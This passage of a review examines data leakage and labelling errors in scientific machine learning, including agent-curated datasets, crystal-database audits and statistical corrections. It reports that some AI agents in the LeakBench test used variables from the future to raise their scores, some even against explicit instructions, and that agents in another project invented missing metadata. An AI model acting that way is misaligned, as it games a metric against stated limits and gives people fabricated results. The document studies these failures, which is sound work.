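Leakage was a common problem in science before agents began to write pipelines. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites surveys by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that had found 294 affected papers in 17 fields by 2023 and 648 in 30 fields by mid-2024. These surveys show how widespread leakage is, but not which kinds do the most harm.

Roth ran experiments on 2,047 public datasets in which each record had one of two outcomes, such as "yes" or "no". In each experiment, he analysed the datasets correctly, then again with one deliberate leak, and compared the AUCs. Some experiments used only part of the collection.

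| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or encoding the inputs with statistics from the full dataset | 0.005 or less |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing an algorithm by its test score | 0.013 |
| Replacing categories with averages calculated partly from the test answers | 0.021 |
| Choosing the best of 10 model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
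| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training | 0.045 in one experiment, 0.016 for random forests in another |
| Copying test rows into the training data, at a rate of 10% | From under 0.01 to about 0.025, depending on the model |
| Ignoring time order when splitting the data | 0.023 on 14 datasets with real dates |

Scaling of this kind, one of the risks that Wilkinson and colleagues raised, made almost no difference in Roth's experiments (top row). It is still worth avoiding, because scaling the data correctly takes little effort.

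The damage from copied rows depended on how easily a model memorizes. Simple statistical models gained little from the copies, while decision trees with no size limit gained the most. At the most extreme settings, such leaks raised the AUC by about 0.07.

Larger datasets reduce some of these effects. The gain from picking the best random seed had almost disappeared by 5,000 rows. The gain from choosing among configurations was still about 0.035 at 100,000 rows, but Roth attributes more than 90% of that to real differences between the models.

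These averages probably understate the risk in merged scientific data. Roth's study covers tables whose rows are supposed to be independent, while a merged dataset often has many records from the same patient, laboratory or instrument. Most public benchmark datasets no longer contain the columns that identify such groups, so Roth could test the effect of splitting up groups on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks. Splitting them up raised the AUC by 0.01.

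Datasets with many variables and few rows, typical of genomics, were also more vulnerable. Choosing variables before splitting the data raised the AUC by only 0.001 on ordinary datasets, but by 0.018 on 49 datasets with at least one variable for every ten rows. The rise reached 0.10 in individual cases.

### Agents that chose variables from the future

An agent can also introduce leakage by choosing inputs that wouldn't be available when the prediction is made. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. In the main test, which used artificial records, the models were supposed to predict this at admission. The records also contained the length of the stay, the procedures performed and later complications. These help to predict death but aren't known when a patient arrives.

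In September 2026, the researchers ran DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ten times each, telling them to get the highest possible AUC. Both models chose at least one invalid variable in every run. When the researchers also told them to predict at admission and use no later information, neither model chose an invalid variable in any run. By the rule of three, ten clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 30%. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the invalid variables under both instructions, but it was tested in only one chat session.

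In the first version of the task, nobody had told the agents when the prediction would take place, so they did not break any stated rule. A simple program with no language model, which added whichever variable improved the score most, made the same choice. The fault lies mainly in asking only for a high score. A clinician would probably have understood the unstated condition, though, and an agent that builds models without supervision needs to account for it too.

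Older models sometimes ignored the condition and used invalid variables even when it was stated explicitly. In August 2026, an earlier DeepSeek model did so in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o did so in four of ten. This evidence is weaker because the raw logs are unavailable.

The invalid variables had little effect on the usual score, the AUC. On real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, they raised it by only 0.07, but they raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38. This second measure reflects how many of the patients a model flags really die, and it is more revealing when deaths are rare, as they were here (2% of admissions). On a separate dataset from several Chinese hospitals, a small model running as an agent scored 0.28 on this measure with the invalid variables and 0.14 without them, so half of its apparent performance would have disappeared in use.

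Data integration can make such leaks harder to notice. A filter that looked for suspicious column names caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names, but in none after the researchers substituted uninformative or misleading ones. A provenance check, which looked up when each value became available, still caught it in all ten. In a much smaller test, an agent chose an invalid variable in three of five runs with the original names and in all five with altered ones. A pipeline that turns "length of stay" into a code and drops the dates would remove the clues that both agents and people rely on.

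### Can software refuse to leak?

For more than a decade, people have known how to avoid most leakage, so better advice may not be enough. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, proposes software that rejects a leaking step when someone tries to run it. The training function accepts only data that has gone through an approved split, and the final test function works only once per test set. A second attempt raises an error instead of passing silently. The same checks would apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

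The software doesn't stop a user from changing the inputs before the split, or from starting a new session and splitting the data again. It also can't detect problems already present in the raw data. For example, it would treat imatinib and STI-571, two names for the same drug, as different compounds and could put one on each side of the split. Roth hasn't yet tested whether the software reduces leakage in practice.

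The provenance check in LeakBench instead rejects any variable recorded after the time of prediction and any variable with no recorded origin. It made no mistakes on 90 test cases, but it doesn't check whether the record is accurate, so a false entry would get through. Both kinds of software therefore depend on the integration pipeline to preserve correct identifiers and dates.

### What happens when researchers corrupt scientific data on purpose

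The best way to measure the harm from curation errors is to add known errors to correct data and retrain the model. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, using an artificial scientific literature with 400 invented materials and about 1,300 reported values for one property. As in many real fields, just over half of the materials appeared in only one paper. They corrupted some values with unit errors, misread digits, swapped labels and other typical faults, then tested the retrained models on the true values of materials absent from the training data.

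With no errors in the data, the average prediction was off by 0.132 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.36. When 15% of the values were wrong, the average prediction error rose by 32%, and when 30% were wrong, it rose by 47%. Using the median value for each material barely helped, because most materials had only one value. Automatic cleaning recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the 15% error rate. But it also removed some correct values, and it made the model slightly worse when the data contained no errors.

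A few large errors can strongly influence a model because many training methods penalize the square of each error. A unit error like lab B's makes a value wrong by a factor of a thousand. Manoj and colleagues calculate that a single error of that size adds as much to the total penalty as about 5,000 correct records, and pulls on the model about as hard as 70 of them.

The average error also understates the harm to a laboratory that is looking for exceptional materials. When 5% of all values were wrong, 39% of the twenty largest were errors. When 15% were wrong, 89% of the twenty largest were errors, so a laboratory that started at the top of the list would spend most of its time on mistakes.

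Errors in the test set made cleaning look less useful than it was. Cleaning reduced the model's error by 22% when measured against true values, but appeared to reduce it by only 16% when measured against uncleaned test data. The uncleaned test data also made both models' errors look almost twice as large as they were.

The exact percentages are not predictions for real data, because Manoj and colleagues chose the mix of errors themselves and made the invented property fairly easy to predict. But they saw a similar effect in their own database of real optical measurements. When they skipped the step that compares values from different papers, the model's advantage over always guessing the average fell from 46% to 37%.

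Small random errors can be harmless. *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026) tested three models of how atoms interact by adding noise to the energies and forces used to train them. The noise had little effect until it was larger than the error the models made without it, after which the models' errors grew with the noise. Flipped labels seem to do more harm. *MOLAR* (2026) reports that most existing models tested on molecular datasets got worse rapidly as more labels were flipped, although it also presents a method designed to do better.

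### When more data makes up for errors

A laboratory may have to choose between a small dataset that experts have curated and a much larger one from an agent, with more errors. If the errors are random, the larger one often wins. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) gives a formula for two classes: D records with an error rate of e are worth about as much as

D(1 − 2e)²

clean records, as long as the training method corrects for the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, 1,000 records are worth 640 clean ones. At 20% they are worth 360, and at 40% only 40.

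Suppose a curator can produce 2,000 clean records in the time it takes to produce 10,000 with an agent, and that 10% of the agent's labels are wrong at random. The agent's dataset is worth about 6,400 clean records, more than three times the curator's total. It would be worth more than the curator's dataset until the agent's error rate reached about 28%.

The results from Khan and Misri roughly agree with the formula. Their classifier reached 79.8% accuracy with 564 clean rows and about 83.5% with all 2,818 rows when a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, so the extra data more than made up for the errors. With 1,413 clean rows, it reached 84.8%. By interpolation, the noisy dataset was as useful as about 1,150 clean rows, or 41% of its size, compared with the 36% that the formula gives. When the wrong labels were easily confused options instead of random ones, the same dataset was only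 as useful as about 550 clean rows. These comparisons rest on one or two runs each, and most of the questions had more than two options, so the close match with the formula may be partly luck.

Adding more data with the same systematic error doesn't reduce that error. Suppose several laboratories have measured the same compound, with an ordinary scatter of 0.68 pIC50 units, and a tenth of the values carry lab B's thousandfold error. The average will be about 0.3 units too high, however many values there are. An average of five clean measurements would typically be off by about the same amount (0.68/√5 ≈ 0.30). The median would be much less affected, since most of the values are right, but it wouldn't help with a compound that only lab B has measured.

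Extra data also helps less once a model has stopped improving. *BMFM-RNA* (2025), another model of gene activity, improved only marginally when its training data grew from 1% to 10% of a large single-cell collection, and its developers decided not to train on the rest. In that situation, a laboratory can discard doubtful records with little loss, as long as it keeps the rare cell types.

Chemists face a harder choice with potency data. *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* shows that stricter rules about which measurements to pool can greatly reduce the noise, but they leave far fewer data points and a good deal of noise remains. A chemist can't tell from the noise alone whether the smaller dataset would produce a better model than the larger one. To find out, they would have to train a model on each and test both on the same carefully checked measurements.

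More data can't replace missing context. If a table of oral bioavailability doesn't record whether patients had eaten, the same drug can appear with two different values, and a model can at best predict something in between. Manoj and colleagues found a similar problem in their optical database, where at least 39% of the accepted records matched another record in every recorded detail but had a different value. Ten times as many records with the same columns would leave a model's predictions just as uncertain, but one more column might resolve much of the conflict.

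## What errors have been found in scientific training sets assembled by machine?

The best-documented error in a training set curated by agents is in the disease labels of scBaseCount, a large collection of single-cell data. Healthy volunteers can be labeled with the disease their study was about. How much this harms models trained on the data is unknown. Audits of datasets assembled by people or fixed scripts have found very high error rates, above 40% in most of the crystal databases that one team checked. These older cases show how far an error in a shared dataset can spread and how long it can last, but they aren't evidence of how accurate agents are.

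### How agents built scBaseCount

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, built scBaseCount from the Sequence Read Archive, where laboratories deposit raw sequencing data. *scBaseCamp*, the preprint that introduced the collection under its earlier name, reported over 230 million cells from 21 organisms and 72 tissues. According to the accompanying documentation, Arc Institute's *scBaseCount*, the January 2026 release holds over 502 million cells from 27 organisms and 75 tissues.

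The work has three stages:

1. Arc Institute's *SRAgent*, a set of language-model workflows, searches the archive for single-cell experiments.
2. SRAgent fills in the metadata for each experiment. The fields include species, tissue, disease, drug or genetic treatment, and whether the laboratory sequenced whole cells or only their nuclei.
3. Arc Institute's *scRecounter*, a fixed pipeline, can take the list of experiments from a database and process them all in the same way.

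The agents choose and describe the data, and ordinary software computes the gene counts. This division makes sense because published counts depend on how they were computed. One common method includes only reads from a gene's exons, the parts that remain in the finished RNA, while another includes reads from the whole gene, so the same cell gets different counts. *scBaseCamp* reports that uniform processing reduces such artefacts. However, uniform processing can't correct a wrong tissue or disease label.

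Arc's staff processed a few datasets by hand instead of using the agents, because the owners had published them without uploading them to the archive. These records have their own identifier prefix, so users can tell them apart.

Arc Institute's *Analysis Code for scBaseCount* includes a notebook for validating SRAgent, so Arc evidently tested the agents' output. But neither the preprint's abstract nor the documentation, which are all that many users will read, gives an accuracy figure for any metadata field.

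Arc intended the collection as training data for "virtual cells", models that predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. In Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025), Yusuf Roohani, the institute's machine-learning lead, presented the agents as an alternative to "relying on manual curation". Arc's *Stack* describes a model pretrained on 149 million scBaseCount cells. Arc also trained its State model partly on the Arc Virtual Cell Atlas, which includes scBaseCount.

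### Healthy controls with a disease label

SRAgent takes disease labels from the abstracts that authors submit to the archive. An abstract describes the study as a whole, so every sample can end up with the same label. According to Arc's documentation, even the healthy controls in a Covid-19 study may be labelled "COVID-19".

If a study sampled 12 Covid-19 patients and 8 healthy volunteers, and all 20 samples are labelled Covid-19, 40% of the labels are wrong. A reviewer who compared the labels with the abstract would not notice the errors, because the study was about Covid-19. The errors are also systematic, because they affect only the controls. Arc's warning doesn't include an estimate of how many samples are affected.

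The harm depends on whether a model is trained on the disease labels. A model trained only on gene counts doesn't use them, but a classifier for Covid-19 would be trained on patients and controls that share one label. If all its healthy examples came from other studies, it could score well by recognizing the laboratory instead of the disease. Blevins and Quigley found a similar shortcut in chemistry.

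The labels also appear outside Arc. Lamin's *Simpler queries for the 2.5B transcriptional profiles* presents a searchable copy of the atlas, and its first example is a query for human brain samples linked to glioblastoma, a brain tumour. The results could include normal brain tissue from glioblastoma studies. Lamin points to Arc's warning in a table further down the page, but anyone who receives only the query results won't see it.

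Errors in cell-type labels could affect training more directly. In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026), the researchers grouped scBaseCount cells by type and gave their model 32 cells at a time from one group, so a mislabelled cell would appear among cells of a different type. They also left out every type with fewer than 1,000 cells. A rare type would therefore be missing from the training data if labelling errors reduced its count below that limit.

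### A comparison with expert curation

Rancho BioSciences has compared scBaseCount's metadata with expert-curated metadata. The company sells curation, so it has a direct interest in the outcome. In *AI-ready data starts with data quality*, Keel, Karim and Ruff tested whether language-model agents could find the right samples for a set of scientific questions. The agents searched three versions of the metadata for the same datasets: the original from GEO, a public archive; scBaseCount's; and one curated by experts for the Single Cell Data Alliance.

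| Metadata | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GEO | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| scBaseCount | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Expert-curated | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Rancho emphasizes the experts' lead, which is the least surprising result. If its own experts also decided which samples were right, their metadata had an advantage. The difference between the first two rows is more informative because the company has less to gain from it. The search found many more of the relevant samples with scBaseCount's metadata than with the original metadata, but 27% of the samples it returned were wrong, compared with 18% for the original.

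Applying a disease label to everyone in a study would produce this pattern. The label would cover patients whom the original records failed to describe, but also the controls. This explanation is a guess, because Keel and colleagues don't break down the errors this way. Arc's own warning is better evidence of the problem, since Arc had no reason to invent it.

### Test data among the training data

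An agent that collects every public dataset will also collect the ones researchers use for testing. *Graph-structured joint-embedding prediction for single-cell transcriptomics* (2026) describes how the developers of the GB-JEPA model checked scBaseCount for overlap with test datasets before training on it.

The researchers compared accession numbers, the archive's permanent identifiers, and found 242 experiment records that belonged to the same project as one of their benchmark datasets. They had 102 of the corresponding data files, containing 86,843 cells, and removed them. They then compared every removed cell with the 22,029,222 that remained, first by which genes were active and then by the exact counts, and found no match. They also rebuilt a gene network they had derived from the collection, because the old version could have contained information about the removed cells.

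The removed cells made up about 0.4% of the data, and the developers didn't train a second model to measure how much the overlap would have raised its score. The check looked for exact copies, so it could also miss a cell that another pipeline had counted differently. Release dates are a poor safeguard against such overlap. The benchmark came out in 2026, a year after the scBaseCount snapshot, but the studies behind it were old enough to be in the snapshot.

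### Impossible charges in crystal databases

The largest audit of this kind concerns metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Chemists screen MOF databases by computer for materials that could capture carbon dioxide or store gas. Without using language models, fixed scripts prepared many of the structures from published crystal data, and other programs assembled hypothetical ones from building blocks.

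*Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) reviews an audit by White and colleagues, whose software works out the oxidation state of each metal atom, roughly the charge the atom must have given everything bonded to it. If that state is chemically impossible, the structure must contain an error.

One record was missing the hydrogens, which X-rays detect poorly, from two water molecules bonded to an yttrium atom. A water molecule is neutral, but a bare oxygen counts as 2−, so yttrium's apparent charge rose from 3+ to 7+, a state it can't have. In another record, a script for removing solvent also deleted positively charged molecules that belonged to the crystal, which made zinc appear to be 3+ instead of 2+.

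White and colleagues used software to check over 1.9 million structures in 14 databases and found error rates above 40% in most of the databases. The software had been right 96% of the time on 14,796 structures that they checked by hand. Other audits found lower rates. *MOFChecker* found significant errors in 38% of the structures in the 2014 version of CoRE MOF, a widely used database, and another team flagged about 25% of the 2019 version. These rates aren't directly comparable because each method defines an error differently. Some rules have also wrongly rejected Cu-BTC, a well-known MOF, because its metal atoms have an unusual arrangement.

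The errors also spread from one database to the next. Several programs took building blocks from faulty experimental structures and reused them in thousands of hypothetical ones. But libraries that didn't use those building blocks had error rates of 21% and 40%, so copying can't be the only cause. Chung and Lah also describe a crystal whose hydrogens a human curator had assigned incorrectly. They consider such errors hard to catch because users trust a record that an expert has reviewed, and nobody knows how common these errors are.

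White and colleagues then re-examined the best candidates from eight screening studies and found that 52% were chemically invalid, close to the 51% reported for the 14 databases as a whole. Unlike in the experiment by Manoj and colleagues, errors therefore don't seem to have been more common among the top-ranked candidates, though the eight studies drew on different databases.

Chung and Lah argue that models trained on these databases will learn the errors, and that models which generate new structures could introduce the same errors into later training sets. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that retrained a model on corrected structures.

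### Agents that repaired the structures

The same databases also provide some of the best evidence in favour of agents. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *LitMOF*, used agents running on Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open-weight model, to compare crystal files with the papers that first described them. One of their examples shows how the comparison works:

1. An agent reads the paper and finds the formula of the crystal's smallest repeating unit, which contains 2 dysprosium atoms and 33 carbon atoms.
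2. The crystal file contains 8 dysprosium atoms, so it should hold four such units and 132 carbon atoms.
3. It contains 176. The file also has 16 linker molecules where there should be 12.
4. The agents conclude that the file records alternative positions of the same linkers as if they were separate molecules. They generate possible corrections and keep the one with the lowest calculated energy.

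The agents processed 128,699 experimental structures and found errors in about 27%, most of them missing or misplaced hydrogens. They repaired 27,011 structures and left out 8,280 that they couldn't fix. The success rate was above 90% for hydrogen and bond errors but only 34% for disorder, where atoms occupy more than one position.

The researchers then checked 1,000 structures by hand, divided by type of error, and judged 988 correct. Of the 12 failures, 9 were among the 400 hydrogen repairs and 3 were among the 200 disorder repairs. In the disorder failures, the right atoms were connected but their positions were implausible, which comparing connections couldn't reveal.

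The 98.8% applies only to the sample, because the researchers deliberately checked more of the difficult cases. Extending the failure rates to all the repairs suggests about 530 faulty structures among the 120,419 in the main version of the new database. The larger uncertainty is in the roughly 93,000 structures that the agents had judged correct from the start. The researchers checked 200 of these and found no errors, which by the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 1.5%, or about 1,400 structures. They were also checking their own system. The agents couldn't have compared every structure with its paper, because only 36,146 of the 53,306 papers were accessible.

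Kim and colleagues also tested whether the repairs changed which MOFs looked promising for capturing carbon dioxide from air. They ran the calculations for 4,256 MOFs, using the original file for each and then the repaired one. A good candidate had to bind carbon dioxide strongly and adsorb it in preference to water. The original files produced 192 candidates and the repaired files 282, but only 46 were on both lists. A chemist working from the original files would have pursued 146 materials that no longer qualified after repair and missed 236 that did.

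These numbers apply only to structures that needed repair, so a screen of the whole database would be less distorted. The repaired structures are also the agents' best reconstruction, and nobody made the materials to see which prediction was right. The test measured how wrong inputs affect a calculation and didn't involve retraining a model.

### Potency values and protein–ligand data

People extracted most of the potency measurements in the ChEMBL database from papers, and researchers then merge them with scripts. In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* (2024), Gregory Landrum and Sereina Riniker compared measurements for compounds tested against the same protein in more than one assay. With only minimal rules about which IC50 assays to combine, almost 65% of the paired values differed by more than 0.3 logarithmic units (a factor of two) and 27% by more than one unit (a factor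 of ten). Requiring most of the recorded assay details to match reduced these shares to 48% and 13%.

Two assays can both be right and still disagree, so most of these differences aren't mistakes in the usual sense. The error is treating the two assays as the same measurement. Landrum and Riniker measured the noise in the data but not its effect on a trained model.

Repeated measurements can also expose unit errors. ChEMBL's curators flag a value as a possible transcription error if it differs from another report by exactly three or six logarithmic units, since ordinary scatter rarely produces exactly those differences. This rule would catch lab B's unit error in the compound that both laboratories tested, but not in the compounds that only lab B measured.

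Protein–ligand data show most clearly how correcting a dataset affects the models trained on it. In the PDBbind collection, people have paired crystal structures of proteins and their bound molecules with binding strengths from the literature. In 2025, David Graber and colleagues searched PDBbind for close matches between the training data and a standard test set from 2016, and found them for 49% of the test structures. When they removed the matches, along with some redundant training data, and retrained leading models, the test scores fell substantially.

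Leakage between the training and test data had inflated the models' earlier scores, and the corrected data hadn't made the models worse. Other teams have found faulty structures in PDBbind and released cleaned versions, but Graber's result concerns overlap and doesn't show how much those faults matter.

### When the source doesn't contain the answer

The Covid-19 labels are wrong because SRAgent looked for a fact about each sample in text that describes only the study. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports a similar problem from machine learning. Its researchers asked agents to work out missing metadata while selecting datasets for a benchmark of models that make predictions from tables. The agents invented details and made poor judgments, so people worked out the metadata through discussion instead.

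The researchers mainly blame the repositories, which usually lacked the information needed for a decision. They still used Claude Code to fill in templates from notes people had written. They give no error rate, and the datasets weren't specifically scientific, so this is an anecdote about one project. But it suggests a practical difference between the two crystal examples and the disease labels. LitMOF's agents could consult a paper that stated the formula, but the disease field had no such source for individual samples.

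### Which cases are evidence about agents?

| Dataset | Curated by | What exposed the problem | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| scBaseCount, disease labels | Agents | Knowing that the labels came from study abstracts | None reported |
| scBaseCount, overlap with a benchmark | Agents | Accession numbers | None, because the developers removed the cells first |
| MOF databases | Scripts, generating programs and some people | Impossible oxidation states, and comparison with papers | Different screening results, but no retrained model |
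| Merged potency data | People, then scripts | Repeated measurements of one compound | More noise in the data, but no retrained model |
| PDBbind | People | A search for similar structures | Lower test scores after retraining |

Only the first two rows concern data that agents curated, and neither shows that a model became worse as a result. A script that downloaded the whole archive would have caused the same overlap, so it isn't really an agent's mistake. The disease labels are a better example of an agent's error, although a hurried person could also have copied them from the abstract.

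The older cases show that faulty curation can change scientific results and go unnoticed for years. CoRE MOF dates from 2014, but the full extent of the errors in such databases became clear only about a decade later. Graber's team published its findings nine years after the date of the test set it examined, although others had already raised concerns about similar structures. By comparison, Arc issued its warning with a release that came less than a year after the first, and the GB-JEPA developers reported the overlap about 18 months after the snapshot.

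Researchers found these errors by checking the data against something independent of the model, such as a chemical rule, a second measurement, the original paper or an accession number. None of the discoveries began with a poor model score. Crystal structures are unusually easy to check because a missing hydrogen changes the charge. No similar rule reveals that a healthy volunteer's cells have been labelled "COVID-19", so finding that mistake requires a record of who the volunteer was.

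## Can the errors that remain be corrected for or traced later?

Researchers can often correct an average or a trend for an agent's errors if experts have checked a random sample of its records, but the individual records stay wrong. Software can find some of the wrong records, but it tends to miss errors that affect everything from one source. When someone discovers a mistake later, a laboratory can find the affected rows and models only if it documented how it produced them. Most of the evidence on correction comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts.

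### Correcting an average

Suppose an agent labels 10,000 tissue samples as diseased or healthy and calls 62% of them diseased. Experts then label 200 randomly chosen samples without seeing the agent's answers. Of these 200, the agent called 124 diseased (also 62%). The experts call 16 of those 124 healthy and 6 of the other 76 diseased. Counting diseased as 1 and healthy as 0, the expert label minus the agent label averages (6 − 16)/200 = −0.05.

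Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the agent's average by adding this difference:

corrected share = agent's share in all records + average difference in the checked sample = 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57

The uncertainty has two sources. The 10,000 samples are themselves only a sample of all possible ones, and the 200 checks give only an estimate of the agent's average error. The 95% margin combines the two:

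1.96 × √(variance of the agent's labels / 10,000 + variance of the differences / 200)

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's labels alone | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| 200 expert labels alone | 57% | ±6.9 points |
| Both, with the correction | 57% | ±4.6 points |

The estimate from the agent's labels alone has the narrowest margin, but that margin leaves out the agent's errors. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected figure comes from the 200 checks. Doubling the checks would reduce its margin to about 3.4 points, while ten times as many agent labels would barely change it.

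Without the agent, experts would have to label about 440 samples to match the corrected margin, so the agent saves a little over half of their work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that this saving is roughly the square of the correlation between the agent's labels and the experts'. The correlation here is 0.78, which predicts a saving of about 60%.

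The correction can also make an estimate worse. For yes-or-no labels, the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the variance of the differences between agent and expert labels is close to the share of records on which they disagree. If 2% of samples have a disease and the agent gets 5% of samples wrong, this variance is more than twice that of the expert labels, so the laboratory would get a better estimate from the expert labels alone.

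*PPI++* (2023) gives the agent's labels less weight when they track the experts' labels poorly, and claims that this always gives better results than expert labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this claim holds only for large samples, because the method has to estimate the right weight from the same few expert labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method improves on expert labels alone only if the correlation between the agent's and the experts' labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. That threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels, which almost any useful agent would exceed, but 0.24 for 20.

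The checked records must also be new to the agent. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the margin is too narrow if the same records helped to train the model. By the same logic, a laboratory that improves its prompt by studying the 200 checked samples needs a new set of checked samples for the correction.

### Correcting a comparison

Scientists usually want to know more than an average, for example whether a disease is more common in older patients. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, extends the same idea to such questions. It gives every record a new value:

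new value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of being checked

The second part applies only to checked records. The prediction comes from a model that predicts the expert label from the agent's label and other information. The model is trained on checked records, excluding the one it is predicting. In the simplest version, the prediction is the agent's label.

In the tissue example, each sample had a 2% chance of being checked. A sample that the agent called diseased and the expert called healthy gets the value 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02 = −49. The correction is this large because each checked sample represents 50 samples, and −49 has no meaning as a label for a single sample. Sixteen values fall by 50 and six rise by 50, so the average of all 10,000 falls from 0.62 to 0.57, as before. The researcher can then use the new values in a regression on age, treatment or laboratory.

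Experts can check rare categories more often than common ones, as long as every record has some chance of being selected and the researcher knows that chance. If experts never check rare cell lines, for example, the method can't correct for errors in them.

High accuracy doesn't remove the need for a correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen by simulating 10,000 patients, half of them on a new antibiotic, and three AI systems that read the patients' notes for side effects. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 on the scale of the paper's statistical model.

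| Simulated AI system | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mainly in patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mainly in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate system gave the result closest to the truth. Its random errors pushed both groups' rates towards 50%, which shrank the difference between them. The second system made the drug look much safer than it was, and the third made it look more dangerous.

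Both corrections rely on the experts' labels being correct. If the experts in the tissue example had missed half of the agent's errors of each kind, the correction would have been −2.5 points instead of −5, giving an estimate of 59.5%. This is another reason to have experts label the samples before they see the agent's answers.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a method for projects with few senior experts. Two ordinary reviewers label the random sample, and a senior expert decides the final labels for a random part of it. The method uses the senior expert's labels to correct for the reviewers' errors, then uses the corrected reviews to correct for the agent's errors. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the senior expert's labels alone, as long as the reviewers' labels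 were informative.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses at least three imperfect labels for each record instead of expert labels. A laboratory would need to choose the sources of those labels carefully, because three models that all miss the note under lab B's table provide little evidence of the mistake.

### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

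In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much labelling errors matter in practice. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used several prompts and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

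GPT-4o performed best. For hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. With the two groups of hypotheses weighted equally, 31% of GPT-4o's conclusions were wrong, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

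The "hacking" in the title refers to a researcher's freedom to choose the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports only one could therefore find support for almost any hypothesis, even unintentionally.

When Baumann and colleagues simply mixed human labels with model labels, false positives stayed at 30% or more. One correction method brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially. But the corrections raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points, because they widen the margin of error. In the tissue example, a difference of 3 points looks certain with the uncorrected margin of ±1 point but can't be confirmed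 with the corrected margin of ±4.6 points.

Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%. In theory, the corrected methods should usually do at least as well. In his essay *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card calls the result "a bit of a mystery" and wonders whether a few cases distort the average. He also cites another study in which design-based supervised learning became worthwhile only with about 800 to 1,000 expert labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that choosing between correction methods involves a trade-off between bias and variance.

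The 31% needs some qualification. Card objects that the study treats human labels as the truth, although a good model may sometimes be more reliable than the human labelers. He also finds many of the hypotheses artificial, since they split texts by features such as length or the presence of a word. Baumann and colleagues themselves found that in at least a third of the wrong conclusions, the estimates from human and model labels weren't statistically distinguishable and had only fallen on different sides of the significance threshold. All the models are also now old. Still, better labels may not fully solve the problem, because in one task labels with an F1 score of 96% led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

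Even a perfect correction fixes only the estimate and leaves the wrong labels in the table. The agent and the experts disagreed on 11% of the checked tissue samples, so about 1,100 of the 10,000 labels are probably wrong, and the experts have identified only 22 of them. A neural network trained on that table would learn from the remaining errors.

### Finding the wrong records

Confident learning looks for wrong labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the steps:

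1. Divide the dataset into parts and train a model on all but one of them. The model then gives each record in the remaining part a probability for every class. Repeat this until every record has predictions from a model that never saw it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gave that class among the records labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag a record if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold.
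4. Remove the flagged records and retrain the model. A laboratory could also have people review them.

The thresholds matter most for rare classes. In the earlier cell line example, 60 of 100 samples from rare lines had wrong labels. Suppose all 100 come from one rare line and the 60 are all labeled as the same common line. A model would give each of the 100 samples a probability of about 60% for the common line and 40% for the rare one. A simple rule that flags every label that differs from the model's most probable one would flag the 40 correct labels. Confident learning compares the 40% with the rare line's own threshold, which is also about 40%, so it can flag many of the wrong labels instead.

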